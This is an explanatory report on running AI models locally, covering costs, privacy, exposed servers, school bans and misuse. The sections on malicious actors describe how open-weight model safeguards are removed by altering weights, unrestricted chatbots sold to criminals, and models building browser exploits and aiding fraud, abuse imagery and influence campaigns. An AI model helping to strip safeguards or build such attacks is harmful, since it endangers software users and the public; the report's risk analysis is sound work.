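### A software firm with its own card

Ellis, whose small company sells infrastructure software, reported in June 2026 that the company's Nvidia RTX 6000 Pro had paid for itself in the first two or three months and had stayed useful since. This workstation card has 96 GB of memory and sold for very roughly $8,000 to $10,000 in 2025.

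At that price, the card must have saved or earned the firm about $2,700 to $5,000 a month. Replacing a single coding subscription could not save that much, because the top individual plans cost about $200 a month and the card would take more than three years to pay off. The saving is plausible for work that a company would otherwise pay for by the token, such as software that analyses text all day. Such bills can be large enough that Uber, Ellis mentions, capped its developers' spending at $1,500 a month for each AI tool.

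The firm still uses hosted models. Ellis relies on Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex for most of his own work, and he would not leave the local model unsupervised. Qwen3.6 27B scored 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in software, against 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Qwen therefore failed on twice as many tasks as Claude, 22.8% against 11.4%, although some people concluded from the scores that the local model was only 12% worse.

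Ellis thinks the real gap is even larger. The test uses faults from public Python projects, so developers can tune a model to it, and much of that code does one thing at a time. His company writes distributed systems in Go, and a mistake in one part of such a system can show up in a quite different part. He has to supervise the local models because they get stuck in loops and invent facts, which happened most often when they were quantised to fit a consumer card. A 96 GB card can hold a 27-billion-parameter model at full precision, so the firm could avoid that problem more easily than the owner of a gaming desktop.

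Migdał's later tests of Qwen3.8 27B seem to contradict this, since they found no clear loss at four bits. But a benchmark with a fixed set of tasks may not show that a model occasionally gets stuck in long sessions. Ellis also wrote before Qwen3.8 came out. He says he has no incentive to favour either side, although his company sells software to customers who want to run things on their own machines.

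### When the hardware pays for itself

The time it takes for a machine to pay for itself is

months to break even = hardware price ÷ (hosted bill saved per month − electricity per month)

A shop owner who pays $20 a month for a chatbot could replace it with a $2,399 laptop that has 32 GB of memory. Running the laptop at 50 watts for an hour each working day costs about 17 cents a month, at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour. The owner would therefore save $19.83 a month and recover the price of the laptop in 121 months, or about ten years. If the owner needed a new laptop anyway and would otherwise have bought the $1,299 model, the extra $1,100 would be recovered in about four and a half years.

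In a June 2026 analysis of 29 models cited by nocode.tech, the median proprietary model cost $6.00 per million tokens and the median open-weight model $0.15. At those prices, a firm whose software processes 100 million tokens a month would pay $600 a month for a proprietary model or $15 for an open-weight one. If the firm instead bought a $5,000 desktop with an RTX 5090, and the machine processed 200 tokens a second at 800 watts, it would run for 139 hours a month and use about $17 of electricity.

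| User | Hardware | Hosted bill per month | Electricity per month | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light, buys a laptop for this purpose | $2,399 | $20 | $0.17 | 10 years |
| Light, pays extra for more memory | $1,100 | $20 | $0.17 | 4.6 years |
| Heavy, replaces a proprietary model | $5,000 | $600 | $17 | 9 months |
| Heavy, replaces a hosted open-weight model | $5,000 | $15 | $17 | never |

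The heavy user in the last row would pay more for electricity than for the hosted service, because one firm seldom has as many requests to process together as a hosting company does. The nine-month figure is somewhat misleading, because a firm that finds a small open-weight model good enough can save nearly all of the $600 by switching to a hosted copy, without buying hardware.

Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, reach a much more favourable result. They find that a $2,000 RTX 5090 running small models pays for itself in 0.3 to 3 months, and they recommend this setup to small businesses. But they assume the card runs at full capacity, producing 95 to 127 million tokens a month, while they expect a small business to need fewer than 10 million.

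GPT-5, the cheapest hosted service in the comparison for most models, is priced at $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and two-thirds of the tokens are assumed to be output. At full capacity, the hosted bill would be about $900 a month, and the card would pay for itself in 2.3 months. At 10 million tokens a month, the bill is $71 and break-even takes 29 months. The comparison's speed of 200 tokens a second for EXAONE 4.0 32B is also optimistic for a single user. Because the model is dense, even at four bits it is limited to roughly 100 tokens a second on this card without techniques such as handling several requests at once. A mixture-of-experts model of similar size, such as Qwen3-30B, can run much faster.

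The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz makes a similar case for heavy users. He processes about 20 million tokens a day and calculates that a $5,000 laptop running Qwen3.5-9B would pay for itself after 556 million tokens, or four weeks. This implies a hosted price of $9 per million tokens, which is typical of a frontier model rather than a 9-billion-parameter one. At $0.15 per million, 20 million tokens a day would cost $90 a month, and the laptop would need more than four and a half years to pay for itself. It would also have to process 231 tokens per second around the clock, which is realistic only if nearly all of them are input.

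Pan and colleagues leave out staff time, which changes the result further. If an employee who costs $50 an hour spends two hours a month on updates and faults, that adds $100 a month, five times the light user's whole bill. For the heavy user replacing a proprietary model, it would delay break-even only from about nine months to ten.

A typical small business falls between these cases. Appalach-AI's *82% of Small Businesses Now Use AI* cites a survey in which the median firm spent $2,200 a year on AI, or $183 a month. If one laptop could replace all of that spending, it would pay for itself in 13 months. But part of the money probably goes on subscriptions for several employees, and on image or bookkeeping tools that a language model does not replace.

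A firm with occasional large jobs can also rent a data-centre chip for about $3 an hour and switch it off afterwards. yjernite notes in *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI* that this flexibility suits uneven workloads, although the customer still misses the economies of scale of hosted services. The firm also has to send its data off-site.

### Privacy and stable prices against upkeep

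People often run models locally for reasons other than cost. An accountant or a clinic can use one on confidential files without sending them to another company. Ellis has business customers who are very strict about where their data goes, and a cheaper hosted service may not be an option for such work. A local model also works on a building site or a ship with no internet connection.

Many small firms say they care about data security and privacy. In the ACT survey, 58% of technology leaders named it as a concern, more than named any other problem. Yet the great majority of AI users in the survey used ChatGPT. They may trust the provider's contract, keep sensitive files out of the chat, or value convenience more than they admit.

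Owning the hardware also protects a firm from price changes. GitHub's Copilot, a coding assistant, once offered 1,500 requests for $39 a month, under three cents each. GitHub then moved its customers to pricing by the token. Ellis takes this as a sign that providers have been selling coding plans below cost. If he is right, the hosted prices in the calculations above may rise, and local hardware would pay for itself sooner. Competition between companies hosting the same open-weight model helps hold prices down, because customers can switch to a cheaper host.

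Despite these benefits, a local model makes errors and needs upkeep. Someone has to check its output, install updates and fix faults, and the firm has no supplier to call when the model stops working. In the ACT survey, 22% of technology leaders named a lack of expertise as a concern, and the share is presumably higher in other trades.

Even people who have run local models before can fail to get a new card working. In a forum thread called *Support for RTX 6000 Blackwell 96GB card*, the buyer of a card like Ellis's wrote that he could not get any language model to run on it, although he had run several on an older Nvidia card and had tried two versions of vLLM, a popular inference engine for servers. An $8,000 card that does not work is a serious loss for a small business, which would lose only a month's fee on an unsatisfactory subscription.

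### Servers left open to the internet

A company that runs its own model also has to secure it. Ollama, the program that starts a model with one typed command, accepts requests only from the same computer by default. An owner might change a single setting so that colleagues can use the model from their own desks, without realising that this lets anyone on the internet use it too.

In January 2026 two security companies published a scan of such machines (The Hacker News, 2026). SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 of them in 130 countries over 293 days, with a little over 30% in China. Many appeared only briefly, and 36% appeared just once. About 23,000 stayed online much more consistently and accounted for three-quarters of all sightings.

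Strangers who find such a server can use it for free while the owner pays for the electricity. They could use it to write spam, and the owner might notice only that the model had slowed down. The danger is greater when the model can do more than write text. Of the servers in the scan, 48% advertised the ability to call tools, which lets a model run functions in other software. If a firm has connected its model to its files, an outsider may be able to get a summary of confidential plans just by asking. SentinelLABS rates this as the most serious risk. SentinelLABS belongs to a company that sells security software, but leaving a server open to strangers is a real mistake and an easy one to make.

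The scan is also one of the few direct measurements of what people run on their own. The most common models had 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72% of all versions used about four bits per weight. Models like these suit a gaming graphics card or an ordinary laptop. The three most common families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2, all old by 2026, so many owners evidently install a model and do not replace it with a newer one.

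The scan does not measure how many people run models locally, however. It missed anyone who kept Ollama's default setting, and it may have counted some machines more than once because home internet addresses change. In one of the researchers' classifications, 32% of the servers belonged to the largest cloud companies, so their users were renting computers rather than running local models. The scan also does not show how many servers belonged to businesses. A small firm can easily avoid leaving its model open to outsiders by keeping the default setting, or by putting the model behind a password or a private network if staff need to share it.

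### Students

Almost all students in Britain now use AI. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports a poll, sponsored by the study-software company Kortext, of 1,054 full-time undergraduates in December 2025. It found that 95% used AI in some way, up from 66% two years earlier, and 94% used it to help with assessed work. Students mostly used it to explain concepts or summarise articles, while 12% had put AI-generated text directly into an assignment. About 17% used it to write computer code.

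The poll did not cover where the models ran, but its examples were mainly hosted products such as ChatGPT and Grammarly. When asked what made them less likely to use AI, 18% of students chose poor protection of their data and 17% chose the price of the tools, both of which a local model would address. More students, 42%, chose the fear of being accused of cheating, which a local model would not prevent.

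Local and open-weight models matter more to students who want to learn how AI works. With the weights, they can change the model, measure what happens and start again, whereas a hosted service returns only answers. Stanford's course CS336 has students write a language model and its training program from scratch, and Karpathy's nanochat lets anyone follow the same stages for the price of a textbook. A student who fine-tunes a small model with LoRA on a laptop can learn most of the method without renting hardware.

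Students can do original research this way too. Dettmers was a doctoral student when he and his colleagues developed QLoRA, as was Muennighoff when his team trained s1. But their published runs used workstation and data-centre hardware, and repeating just the long comparison run for s1 would cost nearly $1,200. A university can easily pay that, but a student working alone would probably have to choose a smaller model.

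Local models put students with cheap laptops at a greater disadvantage than hosted services do. A free chatbot gives the same answers whatever the laptop cost, while the quality of a local model depends on how much memory its owner could afford. In December, the best model listed for an 8 GB laptop was 44 points behind the best for a 32 GB laptop on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index.

Free access has not closed the gap between students from different social backgrounds. Stephenson and Armstrong found that 59% of students from professional and managerial households used AI to generate text, compared with 51% of those whose parents did manual work or had no job. About a fifth of the first group used it for each of coding and data analysis, compared with 13% of the second. Stephenson and Armstrong do not know the cause, but point out that ChatGPT has a free version. Skills and encouragement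 may matter as much as money, and running a local model takes more skill and encouragement than using ChatGPT.

Universities can reduce the difference by paying for the tools. The share of students who said their institution provided AI tools rose from 9% in 2024 to 38% in the latest poll, while 50% thought it should. For work with local models, a shared server or a lab of capable desktops would serve the same purpose as a better laptop for every student and cost much less. Services such as Google's Colab have also long offered free short sessions on data-centre chips, though Google can end a session or change the terms.

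### School bans and software on a student's own laptop

In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States announced AI moratoriums. New York City's lasts one year and covers nearly 600,000 pupils, two-thirds of its enrolment, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Los Angeles followed within hours with a moratorium for all its students, Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) reports.

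New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* bars software with generative AI for pupils up to eighth grade, with exceptions for assistive technology. High school students must take two 45-minute lessons on AI, and may use it under supervision for career courses or in one of five approved trials. The city enforces these rules largely by reviewing products that schools want to use. This works for software from companies that must sign a contract, but a free model that a student downloads at home never goes through the review.

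The Los Angeles Unified School District uses a web filter called Lightspeed on its laptops to block sites and apps that the filter classes as AI tools. A similar program covers tablets. The restrictions affect about 378,000 students, according to Dale's *LAUSD students barred from AI use*. On a personal device, the filter works only while the student is signed in to a district account. Otherwise the district has no rule or technical means to stop students from using AI for schoolwork.

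A web filter has even less effect on a local model. Once the file is on the laptop, the model sends nothing over the internet, so there is no traffic to block. The school could block the download on its own network, but the student can download the file at home or copy it from a friend's memory stick. The district's laptops are much easier to control, because administrators can stop students from installing programs, and a basic school laptop has little memory for a model.

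Even hosted AI is hard to separate from other software because generative AI is now in so many products, according to Victor Lee, who studies AI in education at Stanford and was interviewed for *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026). Google's search page, for example, now shows AI summaries by default, and Los Angeles has simply told students not to interact with them. Lee expects that in practice the districts will turn off chatbots and tools that write essays or solve homework problems.

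Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigns for caution about AI in schools, calls it lazy to argue that a ban is pointless because AI is everywhere. A district can still decide what it hands out and what happens in lessons, and Klein quotes Clancy as saying that such limits push companies to remove their products' worst features. That pressure affects companies that want to sell to schools, but it does not change a model already on a student's laptop.

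So far, local models probably account for very little of the AI use that breaks school bans. A student who wants to get around a ban can open ChatGPT on a phone, which is easier than installing a model and usually gives better answers. Whether students use local or online AI at home, teachers who want to know what they can do without help will have to watch them work in class.

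## What malicious actors gain from a model of their own

Once a model's file is on a criminal's laptop, its developer can no longer control how it is used. The copy is usually weaker and slower than the best hosted model, but no company checks who the user is, reads the requests, closes the account or withdraws the model.

Hosting companies use these powers. Puri notes that in early 2024 OpenAI shut down accounts used by government-linked hackers. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that it had banned a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. The ban came after the thefts, so monitoring limited the damage rather than preventing it. But Anthropic could study what the criminal had typed and warn others, which nobody could have done if the model had run on the criminal's own machine.

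A criminal can get some of this freedom by renting a server instead of owning a powerful computer. The rental company can switch the server off, but it does not normally read what a customer's model writes. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects an underground market in hosted copies of open-weight models. Small versions of that market already exist. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two chatbots that criminals were selling as unrestricted. One was a copy of an open-weight model from Mistral. The other was xAI's hosted Grok with hidden instructions, so xAI could have cut off the chatbot's buyers at any time.

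### Safeguards in weights that anyone can change

Hosting companies use separate programs to scan requests and answers, but anyone running a private copy can leave these out. The refusals a model learned in training remain, but they depend on its weights, which anyone with a copy can change. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that the loss of these safeguards is permanent, since people can copy the files and run them where no one is watching.

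In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic security researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's flagship model, in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same attacks failed on Claude models with their safeguards on.

The 100% figure came from altering the weights. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts Anthropic's computing cost for this at about $4,400, and Anthropic estimates that a practised team could do it for about $1,200. The original GLM-5.3 refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests, while the altered version refused 2% to 12% and did no worse on science questions. Only one person has to pay for the alteration, because others can download the result. Modified copies of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release.

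Anthropic sells a competing model and has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of free ones. Its comparison also partly reflects a difference in access, because most of the techniques require more control over the model than a hosted service gives its customers. The result is still relevant, because withholding that control is the main security benefit of hosting.

Government testers also found the safeguards of such models weak. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the previous version's safeguards did not stop it from helping to build exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. AISI met little resistance from either of the two open-weight models it tested.

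### What past campaigns would have needed

Many kinds of harm do not require a model as large as GLM-5.3. Puri broke real cases of phishing, disinformation, voice cloning and deepfakes into the text, sound and images an AI model would have to produce, and estimated the computing power needed.

| Campaign | Real case | What the models would produce | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | a 2015 fraud that cost the company Ubiquiti over $46 million | 2,500 to 25,000 emails and two images | 15 to 30 days |
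| Disinformation | 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets on Brexit | 50,000 to 100,000 posts | 15 to 30 days |
| Voice cloning | phone calls that imitate someone the victim knows | one spoken reply in a live conversation | 1 to 2 seconds |
| Deepfakes | a 2019 app that turned photographs of clothed people into fake nudes | 75,000 to 150,000 images | 50 to 100 days |

Puri first measured how much calculation and reading from memory each kind of output takes on one Nvidia V100 chip. He multiplied these amounts by the size of the campaign and divided by the time available to get the speed an attacker's machine would need. Nobody knows the exact length of the emails or the size of the images, so Puri repeated the calculation many times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges and kept the middle 95% of the results. He then widened each resulting range by a factor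 of ten in both directions. The upper end allows for extra work, such as researching the victims, and the lower end for more efficient software.

A single V100 or Apple's M2 Ultra could handle much of the resulting range for every campaign. Ten V100s, which Puri says cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for even the highest estimates.

Puri describes this as consumer hardware, which is only partly right. The V100 is a data-centre chip from 2017, and the M2 Ultra went into Apple's desktop workstations, not its laptops. But the speeds Qiu and colleagues measured suggest a high-end laptop could handle the text campaigns too. At 75 tokens each, 65,000 posts come to 4.9 million tokens. With its reasoning switched off, Qwen3.8 27B would generate them in 66 hours at 20.5 tokens a second. Z.ai would charge about $21 for the same number of tokens from its hosted GLM-5.3, so computing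 costs would hardly hold back a propagandist using either a laptop or a hosted model.

The simulation leaves out the harder parts of each crime. In the phishing case, Puri assumes that the attacker already controls the company email accounts used to send the messages. He also assumes about ten emails to each of Ubiquiti's roughly 1,000 employees, although the company said at the time that the fraud had targeted its finance department. A disinformation campaign likewise needs thousands of accounts that the platform does not delete.

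The estimates also assume that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters can do the job. Puri concedes that this is "not totally proven", but expects that such models will soon be able to, if they cannot already.

### How persuasive small models are

The assumption holds up well for political messages. In *Scaling Language Model Size Yields Diminishing Returns for Single-Message Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 24 models of very different sizes write 720 messages on ten American political issues, then measured how far the messages moved the opinions of nearly 26,000 people. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Most of the difference came from whether a model could write a coherent message that stayed on topic. Among models that could, size made no clear difference. According to Puri, models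 with as few as 7 billion parameters beat a human comparison group.

Conversations change opinions more than single messages do, and fine-tuning can make a small model more persuasive in conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a study of about 77,000 people in Britain, Hackenburg and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama, small enough to fit on an ordinary laptop, to choose the most persuasive of several possible replies. This made it roughly as persuasive as OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o.

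But the participants in both studies had agreed to read the messages or talk to the model, whereas a real campaign has to reach people who have not agreed and can scroll past. The experiments therefore show that a small model can do the writing, which was already the cheapest part of most campaigns.

Small models can also make convincing fake faces and voices. Puri cites two experiments in which people identified fakes about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The voice models had fewer than 10 million parameters, and the face models had fewer than a billion.

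The evidence on phishing is less direct. In a 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues, 54% of recipients clicked a link in emails that AI had researched and written. The rate was the same for emails by human experts and 12% for generic spam. But the experiment used hosted AI models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Puri argues that small open-weight models have since overtaken Claude 3.5 in users' votes on LM Arena, but this is weak evidence because voters there compare chatbot answers, not phishing emails. Still, a current laptop model can easily write a short, polite request for a payment.

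### Harm beyond what was already possible

Puri's phishing and Brexit cases predate language models that could write a convincing email, so criminals and propagandists evidently managed without them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that the relevant measure is marginal risk, the harm an open-weight model adds beyond what people could already do with hosted models, search engines and older software.

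To estimate how much risk open-weight models add, Kapoor and colleagues first ask what the threat is, how much of it exists already and how well present defences work. In phishing, for example, spam filters and browser warnings stop many attacks no matter who wrote the email. The researchers then look for evidence that open weights make the threat worse, and ask how easily defences could adapt and what their answer assumes. When they reviewed research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, they found too little evidence to say how much risk open-weight models added.

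The marginal-risk argument is weaker when applied to one release after another. Each new model adds little risk over the one before, so every release in a long series could pass the test while the total risk grew a great deal. The evidence may also come too late, since a developer cannot take back released weights. Marginal risk is still the right measure for judging past cases, if the comparison is with a world without capable open-weight models rather than with last month's models.

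### Sexual images of children and of real people

The harm from private models is clearest in child sexual abuse imagery. Image models often have only one to twelve billion parameters, so a gaming desktop or a good laptop runs them easily. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images and has them taken down, counted 20,254 AI-generated images posted to a single dark-web forum in one month of 2023. Its analysts examined about 11,000 of them and judged 2,978 to be criminal. The charity found that offenders could legally download everything they needed and then generate images offline, where nobody could detect it. It also found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before.

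The charity sees the images, not the computers that made them, and relies partly on what offenders tell each other about their methods. Court cases offer firmer evidence. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with producing such images. They said he had used a freely downloadable image model, and investigators found more than 13,000 generated images on his laptop, many of them of children. He very probably ran the model locally. In February 2025 Europol announced 25 arrests in 19 countries, centred on a Danish man who sold access to abuse images he had generated. It did not say publicly which model he used or where it ran.

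The added harm is large when people use image models to make sexual abuse images of children. Before these models existed, making a realistic image of this kind showing a particular child required either assaulting the child or considerable skill with photo-editing software. Police trying to rescue children must also spend time working out which images show real children.

Fake nude images of adults come from both local and hosted models. The 2019 app in Puri's simulation ran on users' own computers, and about 95,000 people downloaded it in the first week. Copies kept circulating after its maker withdrew it. In 2025 researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute found almost 35,000 downloadable add-ons and other model variants for imitating particular people, nearly all of them women. Users had downloaded these variants about 15 million times. This suggests a lot of private use, though some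 of it will have been on rented machines.

Websites that run the model for the user probably reach more people. San Francisco sued the operators of 16 such sites in 2024. The city said the sites had received over 200 million visits in six months and relied on adapted versions of openly released models. The operators needed a model of their own because a mainstream image service would have banned them.

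A well-known hosted service can also do great damage. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that xAI's Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI restricted the feature after regulators in several countries objected, but regulators could not have made the same demand of the owners of millions of separate copies of a model.

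### Fraud

Investigators rarely find out which model a fraudster used, as Puri acknowledges. In early 2024, for instance, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were deepfakes. The police did not say what software produced the deepfakes.

Statistics on AI fraud are also less informative than they look. Puri mentions a security company's report that phishing rose by 1,265% in the year after October 2022. The company sells protection against phishing, and the timing alone does not show that AI wrote the emails. He also cites a survey by the antivirus company McAfee as evidence that voice-cloning scams affect about 25% of Americans. But the survey included people who only knew a victim, so one victim could account for several positive answers.

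Reported losses have risen much less. The FBI recorded $2.7 billion in losses from business email fraud in 2022, nearly all of it before ChatGPT was released, then $2.9 billion in 2023 and $2.8 billion in 2024. Victims do not report every fraud, and better defences may have offset better emails. Even so, if poor writing had been the main obstacle for fraudsters, losses should have risen sharply. Moving the money without being caught is probably a bigger obstacle.

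### Influence operations

One influence operation switched from a hosted model to its own. In 2024, Recorded Future, a company that tracks online threats, found traces of OpenAI's models in articles from a Russian network that runs hundreds of fake news websites. By September 2025, it reported that the network was using self-hosted models based on Meta's Llama 3, with the refusals removed. The network therefore no longer depended on an American company that could ban it. "Self-hosted" probably means on a server in this case, although the smaller Llama 3 models would run on a laptop.

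Generating text does not guarantee that people will read it. OpenAI described five covert influence operations that it had shut down by May 2024 and rated none of them above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. These operations had used one of the best models of the day, so a weaker private model would not have helped them reach more people.

Using a hosted service also leaves evidence. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. Analysts traced the voice to the hosted service ElevenLabs, which suspended the account. The political consultant behind the calls was later fined $6 million. He might have been caught anyway, since investigators could also trace the calls, but they would have had one fewer lead if he had used a local voice model.

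### Malware that calls a model

Some malicious programs now get instructions from a language model while they run. In July 2025 Ukraine's cyber emergency team described one that it linked to Russian military intelligence. The program sent requests to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and ran the commands it returned, which collected documents from the victim's computer. The model's weights were open, but the program used the model through Hugging Face's online service, so Hugging Face could have blocked its access.

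A month later the security company ESET reported ransomware that ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b locally through Ollama. It turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University, though news reports had called it the first AI-powered ransomware. The prototype is the clearest example of malware designed for a local model, and no criminal is known to have used it.

Including a model is impractical for most malware. The file for gpt-oss-20b is about 13 GB, and few victims have a computer that could run it without slowing down noticeably. Attackers gain more from running a model on their own machine to prepare an attack.

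These cases probably understate the use of local models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish reports on the misuse they find in their own logs, but no one keeps such logs for local models. The many hosted cases show that criminals often use hosted services, but they reveal little about how many also run a private model.

### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

Open-weight models have recently made their largest gains in hacking. In July 2026 AISI tested two of them on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and on simulated company networks. One of the network attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models.

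| Tester | Open-weight model | Comparable to | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, network attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, as reported by Vonk | GLM-5.3 | best US models | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | closed frontier | 6 to 7 months |

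AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the open-weight models appear to be catching up. AISI considers the network result less reliable than the others because it has fewer such tests. The simulated networks also have no staff or alarms to detect an intruder, which makes them easier to attack than a well-defended company. However, AISI did not try to maximize the open-weight models' performance. Those models were also cheaper to run. An attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

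Defenders can use the lag to find and repair flaws first, using the best hosted models. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 let selected organisations find more than 10,000 flaws. By late September, Anthropic considered GLM-5.3 strong enough to build complete exploits too. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on one test, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

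None of these were laptop models. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*, and GLM-5.3 has slightly more. At four bits per weight, either would need more than three times the memory of the best-equipped MacBook Pro. Even the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash is too big for that laptop at four bits, though an Apple desktop workstation with 256 GB of memory could hold it. Vonk reports that Flash turned a known flaw in the Chrome browser into a working exploit in eight hours, which would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Doing this kind of work on a private machine therefore requires at least an expensive desktop, and running the full GLM-5.3 requires a server.

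The tests are also little help in predicting when a laptop will be enough. Laptop models do worst on long tasks, such as breaking into a network.

### The $1,000 Firefox exploits

When programmers fix a flaw in an open-source browser, the fix is often public before users receive the update. An attacker can study the fix, identify the flaw and attack people who still have the old version. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* explains that this used to require scarce expertise in reverse engineering, and that frontier models have largely removed that obstacle. Claude Mythos Preview independently built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox fixes.

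*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test of GLM-5.3. The model had up to 48 hours for each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and it produced a working exploit for all six. Each exploit was a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer without a click. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and the computing cost about $1,000 per version.

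The price excludes much of the preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic test environment, or at least $17,000 for each of the six versions. A criminal group starting from nothing would face some of the same expense, but would not have to repeat it for every new version. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Firefox's maker, Mozilla, repaired on 27 October after Ament and colleagues reported it. Similar attempts on Chrome cost about another $100,000 and failed.

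Ament and colleagues used hosted copies of GLM-5.3, so they did not test a private model. None of the hosting companies, including Z.ai, refused or interrupted the work, which the team had described as a security exercise. Hosting therefore protects the public only if the host monitors what its customers do.

An attacker who wanted privacy could rent a server with eight H200 chips, which has enough memory for GLM-5.3. At 2025 prices of $20 to $40 an hour, 48 hours would cost $960 to $1,920, about as much as the hosted service.

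A laptop would be far too slow. At Z.ai's prices, $1,000 buys about 714 million input tokens or 227 million output tokens. On the M4 Max laptop that Qiu and colleagues tested, Qwen3.8 27B would need 37 days to read that much input or 128 days to write that much output. Firefox now updates every week, so the flaw would be fixed long before the laptop finished. Qwen3.8 27B is also a weaker model and might never find a working exploit.

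### From an exploit to an attack

A working exploit is only one part of an attack. The attacker in the Firefox example still has to get people to visit the web page, find something valuable in their files and turn it into money without being traced. Lambert (2026), a long-time supporter of open-weight models, makes this point in their defence in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* Some weeks after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, he had written that there was little public evidence that much had changed, and that even an open release of Claude Mythos would have been more or less fine.

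By 30 October, a wave of newly disclosed flaws in widely used software had led some people to call the month "Black October", and reported hacks had increased. Lambert mostly stood by his view, but wrote that he was now nervous about it and that "fine" might be the wrong word for a costly change in how companies maintain software. More disclosures do not necessarily mean more harm, because defenders use the same models to find and repair flaws. It is also too early to judge, because companies often discover break-ins months later, and they may never learn whether the intruder used an AI model.

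Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing using GLM-5.2 for attacks soon after its release in June. The discussions do not show that any of the hackers ran it on their own hardware, or that an attack succeeded. Saxe expects the main benefit to be an assistant that helps with every stage of a break-in while the attacker supervises. Criminals have already used Claude this way, but they risked being banned, a risk they would not face with a private model.

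Devices that seldom receive updates may be most at risk. A security specialist quoted by SecureWorld expects cheap hacking models to do the most damage to devices such as networked cameras, door controls and heating systems. Mozilla and Google can get a fix to users within a few days of writing it. But the owner of an old security camera may not know that it needs an update, and the manufacturer may no longer provide any.

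## Small scientific models that could aid chemical or biological weapons

Fraud and hacking rely on general models that write text and code. Models that design molecules raise a different worry, and an experiment in 2021 first drew wide attention to it. The organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons had asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, how someone might misuse software for finding new medicines. The company's model, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules and scores each one, normally giving lower scores to those likely to be toxic. Fabio Urbina, who works on the software, reversed this part of the scoring and left the model running overnight.

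The software proposed 40,000 molecules that met the company's chosen score in less than six hours. They included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and many new substances that the software predicted would be more toxic. Ekins's *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* reproduces the first page of the paper he published with Urbina and two others in 2022. The paper mentions an in-house server, while Urbina says in Radiolab's *40,000 Recipes for Murder* (2022) that he was using a 2015 Mac. He may have started the job on one and run it on the other, but neither is special equipment.

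King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) points out that nobody made any of the molecules. Their toxicity was also only another model's prediction. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, therefore concludes only that a drug-discovery model is easy to redirect towards harm, whether or not these particular molecules would have worked.

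In *A different shade of grey*, the data scientist von Csefalvay (2022) wrote that anyone in the field already knew the scoring could be reversed. But he argued that no such model could reliably tell whether a chemist could make a given molecule at a reasonable cost, and many promising drugs fail for that reason. He also saw little reason for an attacker to want a new nerve agent when the old ones are lethal enough. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, told Radiolab that the company's results were like a list of ingredients for a very elaborate cake that only a top chef with a full kitchen staff could bake.

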